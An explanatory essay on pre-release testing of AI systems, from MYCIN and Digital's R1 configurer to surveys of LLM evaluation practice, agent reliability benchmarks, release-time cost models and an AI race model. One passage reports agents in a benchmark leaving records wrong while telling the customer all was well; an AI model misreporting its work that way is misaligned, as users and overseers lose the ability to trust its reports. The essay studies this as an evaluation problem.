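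Most doctors were satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, a doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other computers at Stanford already held. MYCIN shared a research computer with other users, and a consultation could take thirty minutes to an hour when that computer was busy. Other reasons were that two of the project's medical experts were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the computer scientists wanted to work on a better design. Within five years, new antibiotics had made much of MYCIN's knowledge out of date.

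The evaluators in the blinded study saw only finished prescriptions. This was a sensible way to measure the quality of the advice, but it could not have detected the practical problems that also affected acceptance. The team later said it had been naive to believe that good performance would be enough. For its next system, which helped doctors manage cancer chemotherapy, it began by studying how information moved through the clinic. The program took doctors five to seven minutes to use and replaced a form they had been filling in by hand. Stanford's cancer clinic began using it on a limited scale in May 1981.

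### A guess becomes a commitment

R1 had a client, Digital, from the start. Digital let customers choose the options for its VAX-11/780 computer, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. An average order had about 90 components, out of roughly 420 that Digital supported. For each order, someone had to notice missing parts, add them, and draw diagrams showing the technicians where everything went. Digital had tried and failed several times to automate this work with ordinary software.

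McDermott, in *The Formative Years* (1981), recalls that the Digital manager responsible for the problem at first would not pay for a system. The university built a demonstration version anyway, which by April 1979 had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. McDermott guessed from its mistakes on harder orders that it had about half the knowledge it needed, and he suggested that an adequate version might take four or five months.

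After some discussion, the suggestion "somehow became a commitment", in his words. By the end of September, R1 had to configure at least 75% of orders correctly and be easy to modify so that it could handle the orders it got wrong. The team met the deadline with a day and a half to spare. But the guess about R1's knowledge had been too optimistic. The September version had about 750 rules, three times as many as the demonstration version had in April.

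The fixed date did less harm than it might have because the target was modest and explicitly allowed for errors, and because the date applied only to the university's delivery of the program. Digital ran its formal acceptance test afterwards, in October and November, before it relied on R1 in a factory. The invented insurance project had no such separate period for testing.

### Fifty orders and twelve mistakes

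R1 configured the 50 most recently booked orders in batches of ten, and a group of six experts checked the results. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the other 48, or about 58 hours in all. After each batch, they reported the mistakes they had found. McDermott corrected the rules, an engineer at Digital corrected the component descriptions, and R1 configured the faulty orders again along with the next batch.

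The experts found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten concerned details that the people who normally configured orders did not specify at all. The experts were impressed, and thought R1 would probably do better than those people, whose attention sometimes lapsed. Digital did not test this by having people configure the same 50 orders, as the MYCIN team had done with its ten cases. The conclusion from the test was that at least one factory should start using R1 regularly.

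Twelve mistakes in 50 orders is a rate of 24%, but a sample of 50 cannot fix the rate precisely. Assume for the moment that each mistake spoiled a different order. If the true share of wrong orders is *p*, the share found in samples of 50 has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/50). The 95% interval (here in the version known as the Wilson interval) contains every value of *p* for which the observed 24% lies within 1.96 standard deviations:

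|0.24 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/50)

Solving this gives a range from about 14% to 37% for the share of orders R1 could have been getting wrong, based on the test alone.

Even this wide range depends on assumptions that the test did not fully meet. The number of mistakes may differ from the number of wrong orders. *R1*, a shorter conference paper with the same title (McDermott, 1980), describes the 12 mistakes as pieces of faulty knowledge. One order could expose several of them, and one of them could make several orders wrong. If all 12 had occurred in six orders, the rate of wrong orders would have been 12%, with an interval from about 6% to 24%.

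The calculation also assumes that the 50 orders were independent and a random sample of what Digital's customers would order later. They were the 50 most recent orders, and by June 1980 the average order had become considerably more complex.

Finally, the interval assumes that one unchanged system configured all 50 orders. The developers corrected R1 after every batch, which was a good way to improve it but meant that the experts tested several slightly different versions. The final version configured all the faulty orders correctly, but this is weak evidence of its error rate because the developers had just used those orders to correct the rules. To measure the final version, Digital would have needed new orders. A system that gets only 90% of orders right has less than a 5% chance of getting 29 in a row right, so 29 new orders without a mistake would have been fair evidence of a higher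 accuracy than that. At an hour each, checking them would have taken the experts about four more working days.

### Eight months in the factories

Digital began using R1in January 1980 and extended it to all its assembly plants in the United States during the year. From May to December, plant staff filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders R1 processed. This disturbed many people at Digital, who had expected after the test that R1 would soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly.

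The 40% overstates how often R1 was at fault. An engineer examined each report, and McDermott says that the causes fell fairly evenly into five classes:

- a wrong description of a component in R1's database
- a wrong rule
- a missing rule
- an error in the order as someone had entered it
- a misunderstanding by the person who filed the report

Only the first three are faults in R1. If each class made up a fifth of the reports, about 24% of orders (three-fifths of 40%) had a real fault, and about 76% did not. McDermott did not publish this estimate, which is calculated from his rounded figures and leaves out any faults that the plants failed to notice. By this estimate, R1 performed at about the level promised for September 1979, and well below the 90% that people had come to expect.

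The rate is again 24% partly by coincidence, because the test counted mistakes, the plants counted orders, and the program had changed in between. In early 1980 the university rewrote R1 in a newer version of its programming language, which reduced it to about 500 rules. McDermott mentions no formal test of the rewritten program, so some of the faults the plants reported may have been new.

His explanation is that R1 was still very inexperienced and had handled "only a tiny fraction" of the possible orders. Fixing 12 mistakes might have made so little difference if, for example, R1 had 500 faults that each affected one order in 2,000. Fifty orders would then reveal about 12 faults, and fixing those would reduce the mistakes only from 25 to about 24 per hundred orders. The real faults surely varied in frequency, and fixing a common one would help much more. Still, by December, Digital and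 the university had added about 100 rules to fill gaps found through problem reports, which suggests that the 12 mistakes reflected only a small share of R1's faults.

R1 could be useful despite this error rate because a person checked its work. Technical editors in each plant had been drawing the assembly diagrams. The editor who had handled VAX-11/780 orders became R1's "supervisor", examined every diagram, and passed the correct ones to the technicians. Companies use similar human checks on today's AI agents. The supervisor's reports also served as test results, giving Digital's developers a steady supply of real orders that R1 had got wrong. This checking took a skilled person's time on every order, including the large majority that were fine. The human checks were not fully reliable either. If a fifth of the reports were misunderstandings, people were raising false alarms on about 8%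 of orders.

Some problems arose from R1 working as designed. About a fifth of orders arrived incomplete, and one of the main reasons for building R1 was to add the missing components. In July 1980 a plant manager complained that these additions made the diagrams less useful. The plant assembled what it could of an incomplete order while asking the customer about the rest, so it needed a diagram showing only the parts listed. The developers changed R1 to configure such orders twice, once with the missing parts and once without, which took one person less than a month. In the acceptance test, experts had judged whether the configurations were correct, but the test had not covered how a plant would use them.

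McDermott thought R1's supporters at Digital had accepted that it would need a long apprenticeship, but not that it would keep making mistakes afterwards. They regarded it as a program, and people expect a finished program to have no bugs. He thought they should regard it as an expert. "When experts are finished, on the other hand, they're dead," he wrote. He was unsure whether Digital, or any large company, would be willing to give much responsibility to a program it knew to be fallible.

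## What product teams test before release today

Digital's experts could tell whether R1 had configured a computer correctly, and they spent about 58 hours checking its work. The software firm in the invented insurer example has only three weeks left for testing, and its assistant may answer the same claim differently from one day to the next. Such firms can choose among several kinds of test that differ in cost and in which mistakes they miss.

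### Test sets and graders

A *fixed test set* is a list of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether the product did it correctly. One task for the insurance assistant might consist of a water-damage claim, the customer's policy, and the payout that two experienced handlers agreed on. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. The test writers should prepare a working answer to each task to show that it can be solved. They should also test cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't, so the insurer's set needs claims the assistant should settle and claims it should hand to a person.

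Ordinary code takes less time and computation to run than any other grader. It can check, for example, that the right amount reached the payments database. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* describes a set of such tests that runs in under five seconds, so a programmer can rerun it after every change.

A small set of test tasks detects only large changes. If the assistant passes 80% of 50 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 percentage points, so a real drop of five points could easily go unnoticed. Anthropic thinks small sets are good enough at first because early changes to a product tend to have large effects.

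The expected answers may be wrong too. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a popular customer-service test because other researchers had found errors in them. The agents were significantly more accurate on the remaining tasks. Grading code can also reject a good answer that nobody foresaw. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

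People can grade things that code cannot, such as whether a letter refusing a claim is clear and polite. They mark each output against written criteria or choose the better of two. This is slow, and a handler who needs five minutes per claim will take 25 hours to grade 300. Teams check other graders against expert judgement, but experts disagree with each other, as MYCIN's evaluators did about four times in ten.

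A second language model can grade thousands of outputs overnight, scoring each against set criteria and sometimes a reference answer. This costs more than code-based checks but much less than human grading. However, the scores may vary from run to run, and the second model may make the same mistakes as the first. Anthropic therefore advises teams to compare its scores regularly with those of human experts.

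### Past cases and informal trials

The insurer could also run the assistant on last year's claims with the outcomes hidden. Real files contain odd invoices and missing pages that engineers might not think to invent. The run is quick, but it takes time to get permission to use customers' files, work out what the handler knew at the time, and have an expert judge each case where the assistant and the handler differ.

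Nobody created those files as a test, though. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses driverless cars to explain how operating records can mislead. The recorded event may be a poor measure of what the evaluator cares about, and the number of opportunities for failure may be unknown. Conditions may differ from those in which the system will work, and the records include only what somebody chose to log. The insurer could have all of these problems. A payout that nobody disputed may still be wrong, and the detail that settled a claim may have come by telephone and never reached the file.

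A closed file also contains no customer reply to any new question the assistant asks. Teams often have another model play the customer instead, but the simulated customer may be more patient and better informed than a real one whose kitchen has just flooded.

The quickest test is to use the product and see whether it seems right. Engineers type in whatever occurs to them, or colleagues use the product in their own work for a week. This needs no data set and can reveal a serious fault within minutes. But people tend to try the cases they had in mind while building the product, and unless they keep a record, they can't repeat the test on the next version.

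### What teams report doing

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, between February and May 2025. The products ranged from legal search to voice control for cars. Twelve of the 19 described starting with informal trials, which the industry calls "vibe checks". Some were fairly systematic. The designer of a creative-writing assistant ran similar prompts for different characters, considered how the replies would sound aloud, and entered marks in a huge spreadsheet. Fifteen interviewees worked with experts in the field and 13 had tried automated tests, but only three had a model grade their product's output.

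More surprisingly, 17 of the 19 had trouble turning their results into improvements. A woman who tried one training chatbot found it patronising. The team believed her but could not tell from her comment whether to change its tone, persona, reply length or the order of the conversation. Scores could be just as hard to act on. One interviewee's company measured how well answers were grounded in customers' documents. She asked what the developers would do about a score of 0.5, and the best answer she got was that they would watch for trends.

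A low score may come from the model, its instructions, the search that supplies it with documents, or a combination. One participant linked every test to a written requirement, so that a failed test at least showed which requirement the product had missed. The insurer's firm could also test whether the assistant finds the right policy before testing whether it proposes the right payout.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that already had real users. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no formal benchmark, meaning a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on experts, users' comments, monitoring, and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. Of the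 five teams that built a benchmark, one had experts write the answers from scratch, and four used existing material such as logs and support tickets.

Building a benchmark in a regulated field could take months of collecting and labelling data. One team that faced this made an agent that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. The agent's mistakes became apparent only later, as financial losses or delays for patients. The claims assistant would have much the same problem.

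In the survey, 74% of respondents said that people checked their agent's output, 52% used a model as a grader and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could choose several methods, so the 74% is better read as the share who used human evaluation at all, not the share who relied primarily on it, as Pan and colleagues describe it. Only 31 people answered the question, and even if they had been a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 57% to 86%. On a separate question about autonomy, 68% of 60 respondents said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

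All the interviewed teams that used a model as a grader also had people review its work. On two of these teams, experts checked the outputs the model graded with low confidence, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample is essential because reviewers would otherwise miss errors the model made with high confidence.

*In-IDE Toolkit for Developers of AI-Based Features* (Sokolov, Gasparian and colleagues, 2026), the third study, comes from JetBrains, which sells programming tools. It combined a survey of the company's research panel with interviews of eight engineers. In the survey, 58% tested AI features by hand, 42% used customer feedback or data from the running product, 23% built automated tests with specialised tools, and 10% had no formal approach. The interviews suggested that engineers without a background in machine learning often skip evaluation before release and instead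 try out a prototype themselves, ship it, and wait for users' reports.

None of these samples can show how common a practice is across the industry. Van der Maden and colleagues recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences. Pan and colleagues also drew on their own networks, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. Teams that test badly may have been less willing to talk, and both studies predate the current models. Sokolov and colleagues describe their survey without giving the number of respondents, and they were presenting a tool meant to solve the problem they found. Still, all three groups found that people do most of the testing by hand. An earlier Microsoft study with 332 survey responses, which van der Maden and colleagues summarise, found that manual testing took up about 77% of teams' testing effort.

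### How much a clean test shows

Suppose the firm tests the assistant on 300 claims and finds no mistakes. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happened.

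| Clean trials | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures this allows at 300 claims a day | Failures this allows at a million requests a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | about 10% | 30 a day | 100,000 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 3 a day | 10,000 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 2 a week | 1,000 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 1 a month | 100 a day |

The true failure rate may be far below the 1% limit, but the test cannot rule out a rate that high, because an assistant that fails on 1% of claims still has about a 5% chance of handling 300 without a mistake. Even a perfect result on R1's 50 orders would have been consistent with a failure rate of about 6%. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%, and once the engineers fix it, they have to start the count again.

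The rule also assumes that the test claims resemble the ones customers will send. A team learns little about how its product will handle photographs of handwritten forms by testing it on three hundred tidy examples written by two engineers.

### Many steps and repeated runs

An agent may need many steps to settle one claim. If each step has an independent 95% chance of success and any mistake spoils the result, a 20-step task succeeds only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. To complete 95% of such tasks, the agent would need to get about 99.7% of its steps right. After ten steps, the chance that it has made no mistake is still about 60%, and a person who checks the work then can stop a mistake from spreading. This may partly explain why so many agents in Pan and colleagues' survey stop within ten steps.

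The formula is crude, because agents can notice and fix their own mistakes, and one early misunderstanding can ruin everything after it. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) found in *One Success Isn't Reliability* that the number of steps explains only part of a task's difficulty. They tested models on 507 simulated office tasks from five fields, including retail and car insurance. An agent talked to a simulated customer and changed records, and a program then checked that it had changed the right records and no others. Retail and car insurance tasks needed about the same number of actions (4.4 and 4.7 on average), but 14 models averaged 59% success in retail and only 33% in insurance. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 69% of retail tasks and 8% of insurance tasks, so an insurer can't rely much on a score from another field.

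In about a tenth of failures on average, the agent had successfully changed something but left the records in the wrong state, sometimes while telling the customer that all was well. A grader who read only the conversation, without checking the records, could have passed those attempts.

Li and colleagues also ran every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts, but it succeeded all 20 times on only 47.5% of tasks. For Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. The gap between the models was about 9 percentage points in average success and about 30 in consistent success, so a firm comparing only their average scores would miss most of the difference.

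If all tasks had been equally hard and all runs independent, Claude Opus 5 would have succeeded 20 times in a row on only 0.03% of tasks (0.665²⁰). The actual figure is much higher because failures cluster on certain tasks. Once a product team has identified those tasks, it can assign them to people. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) adds that even repeated runs of one task are often not independent.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves over repeated runs. A single run cannot distinguish tasks the agent always solves from those it sometimes solves. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 of 87 tasks passed at least once in five runs, but only 12 passed every time. In one category of analytical tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), 11 of 13 agents never got a task right on all three attempts. Rerunning tasks that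 always fail adds little, so that time is better spent testing new cases.

Repeated runs are a poor substitute for independent trials, so *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between runs from variation between tasks. If the firm's 300 clean trials were 30 claims run ten times each, the usual correction for clustered samples would divide 300 by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per claim and *ρ* is the share of the variation that lies between claims. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports a *ρ* of 0.78 for one agent's scores. With that value, the 300 trials would be equivalent to about 37 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 1% to about 8%. The insurer's *ρ* could be quite different, but the firm would learn more from 300 different claims.

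### Failures too rare to find

Some systems must fail so rarely that no practical test could confirm that they meet the requirement. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long such a test would take for systems such as aircraft controls, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this standard fails on average once in about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

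They then considered whether developers could repair each fault as they found it and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Using data from six experimental programs, they estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would still take at least 45,000 years.

Their argument has an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. For a system that gets one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, they calculated that demonstrating the same standard would take about 1.3 years. A claims assistant is closer to this case than an aircraft is, since a computer can run through a year's claims in hours. But someone also has to decide whether each answer is right, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that this often takes longer than running the test. Ashmore (2014) is more optimistic in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software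 Reliability*, arguing that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case and is worth measuring where possible, though he does not expect this to be practical everywhere.

Most AI products can tolerate far more than one failure in a billion, but an occasional failure can do serious harm, such as sending one customer's medical file to another. To show by testing that this happens less than once in a million claims, the firm would need about three million independent trials without such a failure. It would do better to give the assistant access to only one customer's file at a time. Several teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed restricted their agents in similar ways. The agents could read data but not change it, worked in an isolated copy of the system until their changes passed a check, or had only the permissions of the employee using them.

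### Whether informal testing is neglect

Van der Maden and colleagues see manual, informal testing as a necessary adaptation to language models, because the same general-purpose model can do many things nobody planned to measure, its outputs vary, and users can reasonably disagree about what is good. Earlier researchers treated such testing as a problem to solve with better metrics. The training chatbot example supports Van der Maden and colleagues' view, since nobody would have written a test for a patronising tone before a user complained of one. But their evidence is practitioners' accounts of their own methods, and none of the three studies compared product failure rates after formal and informal testing.

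Some of what JetBrains found looks more like inexperience than a decision not to test, since it involves engineers who do not know how to build a test set. Anthropic's account falls between the two views. The company says teams can get surprisingly far with manual testing and intuition, but run into trouble once a product is widely used, when users complain that a new version feels worse and the team has no way to check. Anthropic relied on informal feedback when it started developing its coding product, Claude Code, and added systematic tests later. It also says a team with good tests can move to a new model in days, while a team without them needs weeks. Anthropic benefits when customers upgrade quickly, but the point is plausible for any product whose underlying model keeps changing.

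Informal trials are a sensible way to discover what to test, but they are weak evidence of how often a product fails. Even 30 attempts without a mistake are compatible with a failure rate of 10%. That evidence may be enough while a claims handler checks every proposal, but not once the assistant pays claims by itself.

In the clearest case of neglect in the interviews, a data scientist described what happens when an evaluation finds problems late in a project and offers no solution. He said the team launches anyway and promises to deal with the problems later, leaving the product with known faults that nobody will ever pay to fix. The choice of method had little to do with this neglect.

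## Calculating when to stop testing

A team that launches with known faults has decided, perhaps without calculating it, that fixing them would cost more than leaving them in. Software engineers began calculating this in the 1970s with *reliability growth models*, which use the times at which testers found past faults to estimate how many remain. In 1980, Goel and Okumoto assigned costs to the faults and the testing, and derived when a company should stop testing. Their formula is useful for seeing how competition and losses borne by other people shorten testing, although it describes language models badly.

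### How quickly testers find faults

Goel and Okumoto's model assumes that a program starts with a certain number of faults, that testing is equally likely to expose any of them on any given day, and that programmers remove each one as soon as it appears. Testers then find faults quickly at first and more slowly later, because fewer are left. The expected number found by time *t* is

*m*(*t*) = *a*(1 − *e*⁻ᵇᵗ)

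Here *a* is the number of faults that testers would find if they tested forever, and *b* is the rate at which they find the remaining faults. With *a* = 100 and *b* = 0.05 a day, they find about 5% of the remaining faults each day, so they have found 39 by day 10, 63 by day 20 and 95 by day 60. A team doesn't know either number in advance, so it estimates both from its own fault record by choosing the values that make the dates on which it found faults most probable.

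Finding the last faults takes most of the testing time. *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988) uses a closely related model to describe a program that will fail 100 times before it is free of faults. The first 63 failures take ten hours of computing time. By the same formula, finding practically all of the other 37 takes another 90 hours.

### The best day to release

To choose a release date, the company needs three prices: *c*₁ for fixing a fault before release, *c*₂ for fixing it afterwards, and *c*₃ for a day of testing. Fixing a fault after release costs more, partly because the fault may already have harmed customers. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, add up these costs over the life of the software. If that life is long enough for every remaining fault to surface,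 the total cost of releasing on day *t* is

*C*(*t*) = *c*₁*m*(*t*) + *c*₂(*a* − *m*(*t*)) + *c*₃*t*

Another day of testing finds about *abe*⁻ᵇᵗ faults (the slope of *m*(*t*)) and saves *c*₂ − *c*₁ on each of them. The company should continue while this saving exceeds the cost of the day, and stop when the two are equal:

*ab*(*c*₂ − *c*₁)*e*⁻ᵇᵗ = *c*₃

Solving for *t* gives the best release time:

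*t*∗ = (1/*b*) ln(*ab*(*c*₂ − *c*₁)/*c*₃)

If each of the program's 100 faults costs $1,000 to fix before release and $10,000 after, finding one in testing saves $9,000. If a day of testing costs $5,000, testing is worth continuing until the daily saving falls to that amount. Testers find five faults a day at first, saving $45,000 a day. By day 44 they find only about one every two days, saving about $5,000 a day. The company should therefore release after 44 days, with about 11 faults still in the program.

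| Release day | Faults left | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 50 | $617,000 |
| 30 | 22 | $451,000 |
| 44 | 11 | $420,000 |
| 60 | 5 | $445,000 |
| 74 | 2 | $492,000 |

Missing the best release day by about two weeks adds only 6% or 7% to the cost, so the company does not need very exact estimates. But releasing 30 days too early adds nearly $200,000, while releasing 30 days too late adds a little over $70,000. With these prices, a company that is unsure of its numbers should lean towards waiting.

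Strong competition can reverse that advice. *Optimal Software Development*, a mathematical study of how to divide effort between building and debugging, concludes that it may then be better to release early with more errors than late with fewer. In that case, a manager who underestimates the cost of errors may do better than one who overestimates it.

### Competition and other people's losses

A day of testing costs more than the testers' wages. In 1983, Koch and Kubat added a penalty for late release to the calculation. For the invented software firm, this would be the penalty in its contract with the insurer, and for a frontier developer it would mostly be the loss of customers who choose a rival's model in the meantime.

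Suppose competition adds $15,000 to the cost of each day of waiting, raising it to $20,000. The best release date then moves from day 44 to day 16, with 44 faults left instead of 11. Each fault is as harmful as before. Most of the extra $15,000 may not be a loss to society, because the company's lost sales go to its competitor. Users lose something if they have to wait for a better product, but probably less than the company does. Frontier developers have reportedly cut their testing time too, but the formula can't show whether competition was the reason.

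The company may also not pay for all the harm its faults cause. Suppose two thirds of the $9,000 extra cost of fixing a fault late falls on other people, such as claimants who are wrongly denied a payout and never complain. The company then saves only $3,000 for each fault it finds before release. At the original cost of $5,000 per day, it stops testing on day 22 with 33 faults left. Stopping on day 22 instead of day 44 saves the company about $43,000 and costs the other people about $133,000.

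| | Saving per fault that the company counts | Cost of a day's delay | Release day | Faults left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company bears all costs, no competition | $9,000 | $5,000 | 44 | 11 |
| Competition | $9,000 | $20,000 | 16 | 44 |
| Others bear two thirds of the harm | $3,000 | $5,000 | 22 | 33 |
| Both | $3,000 | $20,000 | 0 | 100 |

In the last row the company does not test at all, because even the first day of testing, when faults are easiest to find, would save it $15,000 and cost it $20,000.

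A negative externality is a harm that falls on people outside a transaction. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) illustrate this with a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a brake problem that could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' occupants. They expect AI companies to spend too little on preventing such harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace to its source. It gives the example of people whose faces appear in AI-generated sexual images.

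Very large harms pose a further problem because a company cannot lose more than it can pay, as Askell and colleagues mention in a footnote. Suppose a company worth $50 million releases a product that has a one in a thousand chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but the company's own expected loss is at most $50,000. This would be true even if a court always found the company liable, because the company would go bankrupt.

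When one company supplies the model and another builds the product, one can bear losses that the other could have prevented. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to several competing firms. Only those firms pay for accidents, but they will pay more for a safer model, so the provider gains from safety work. It may still do too little because it has to share the gains with its customers when they bargain over fees. Competition, however, generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. In the insurance example, the software firm might test thoroughly to win insurers from its rivals, while the developer of the underlying model leaves some useful safety work undone.

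Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors such as bad advice and offensive language, and excludes catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It argues that fierce competition will produce considerable spending on safety for many kinds of accident, since a safer product is often a better one, but that frontier developers neglect research on rare catastrophes. So competition does not shorten every kind of testing equally, because it gives developers good reason to look for the faults that their customers will notice.

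### The formula on real fault data

Researchers have published many versions of the release formula, but Nagaraju and Fiondella found that most are unused or untested. The usual way to demonstrate one is to fit the model to a complete record of faults and compute the best release date, which by then has long passed. Nagaraju and Fiondella instead simulated a company deciding when to release while testing was still under way. Using a published record of 397 faults, they fitted Goel and Okumoto's model to the early part, then refitted it after each additional 500 units of testing time. They assumed costs of $100 for a fault found before release, $15,000 for one found after, and $20 per unit of testing time.

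The formula first recommended release at time 30,500. Releasing then would have cost about $2.32 million, 21% more than the true optimum of $1.92 million at time 79,397. Calculating backwards from these costs gives about 110 faults still in the software at the earlier time, compared with about 20 at the optimum. If the company had waited for repeated confirmation, the excess cost would have fallen to about 5% after another 20 rounds of testing and refitting, and to 0.3% after 42 rounds.

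This is decent evidence against releasing the first time a calculation allows it, but it doesn't support using the number 42 as a general rule. Nagaraju and Fiondella found it in hindsight, from one data set, and a company in the middle of testing would not know how long to wait. They also had to assume that the 397 recorded faults were the only ones, which they considered unlikely. If more faults remained, releasing early would have looked even worse.

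In *A Sequential Software Release Policy*, Chang (2004) proposes a rule that recalculates after each failure how much longer to test. If the program runs that long without failing again, the company releases it. Otherwise, programmers fix the fault and the company recalculates. Chang applied the rule to an older set of failure data in five cases, varying the prices and the length of time after release for which a failure counted. In four cases, the company would have released the program before the seventh failure. In the fifth, which differed from the first only in that testing cost a tenth as much, it would have waited until after the 52nd. A manager who wanted a particular release date could probably get it by adjusting the prices.

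### Why the formula does not fit AI models

Programmers can usually fix a fault in ordinary software by changing a few lines. But if a language model tends to misread handwritten dates, there may be no separate part of it to correct, and it isn't clear how to count the faults. Reading a 7 as a 1 could count as one fault or as a different fault for each style of handwriting, so *a* has no obvious meaning. The formula is better suited to the ordinary code around the model, where an engineer can find a fault such as a broken connection to the policy database, fix it and cross it off.

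Retraining can also create new faults. Rushby describes a partial correction for imperfect repairs, the fault reduction factor *B*, which is the average number of faults that programmers remove per failure. A program with 90 faults and a *B* of 0.9 will fail 100 times before all its faults are gone. With a *B* of 0.3 it will fail 300 times, and with a *B* of zero it will never be free of faults. The correction assumes that *B* lies between zero and one. If retraining adds more faults than it removes, *B* is negative, and the curve of faults found no longer levels off. Nobody has published a value of *B* for a language model, but some models became less accurate when researchers retrained them to sound warmer, which shows how a repair could make a model worse.

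AI developers had a version of this problem before neural networks became common. Rushby quotes the computer scientist David Parnas on programs whose developers added a rule whenever they found a case the existing rules did not cover. Parnas thought this usually made the programs' behaviour "poorly understood and hard to predict". The engineers who add a sentence to the insurance assistant's instructions after each mistake are working in much the same way.

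Goel and Okumoto also treat all faults as equally easy to find. Suppose instead that testers find half of the 100 faults at a rate of 9% a day and the other half at 1%. They still find about five on the first day, as in the original example, but by day 44 about 33 faults are left instead of 11, and nearly all of them are hard to find. This matters less if those faults also rarely cause trouble after release, but customers may use a product quite differently from testers. Rushby gives the example of a text editor that has a 97% chance of working for eight hours without failure when a secretary uses it, and 83% when a hacker does. People use a chatbot in many more ways than they use a text editor.

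The stopping date also depends on the estimated cost of a failure. Because the formula takes the logarithm of *c*₂ − *c*₁, multiplying that difference by ten always adds the same amount of testing time, which in the example is ln(10)/0.05, or 46 days. Two managers whose estimates of the harm differ by a factor of a thousand would choose dates more than four months apart. Their estimates could plausibly differ that much when the failure is a model helping someone to build a weapon, or a stranger receiving a patient's medical file. Companies can partly avoid estimating the cost by agreeing on how much failure to tolerate, as some online services later did with error budgets.

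The comparison behind the formula still makes sense for an AI product. A team can count how many new kinds of failure each day of testing reveals, and ask whether those it would find tomorrow are likely to justify another day of testing. The team should be careful about treating a falling count as good news, because it may mean that the testers have run out of ideas rather than that the product is improving.

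### A race between developers

In the worked example, competition cost the company a fixed $15,000 a day, but in practice this cost depends on what competitors do. If every developer tested for another month, none would lose many customers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this situation, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI.

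Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

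A large *µ* means differences in skill mostly decide the race, and a small *µ* means a team can gain a lot by cutting precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *es* to it, so it gains *εes*/*µ*. But its AI is now more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. No team wants to change its choice when the gain and the loss are equal:

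*es*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, they are less careful when there are more teams, when enmity is higher or when *µ* is smaller.

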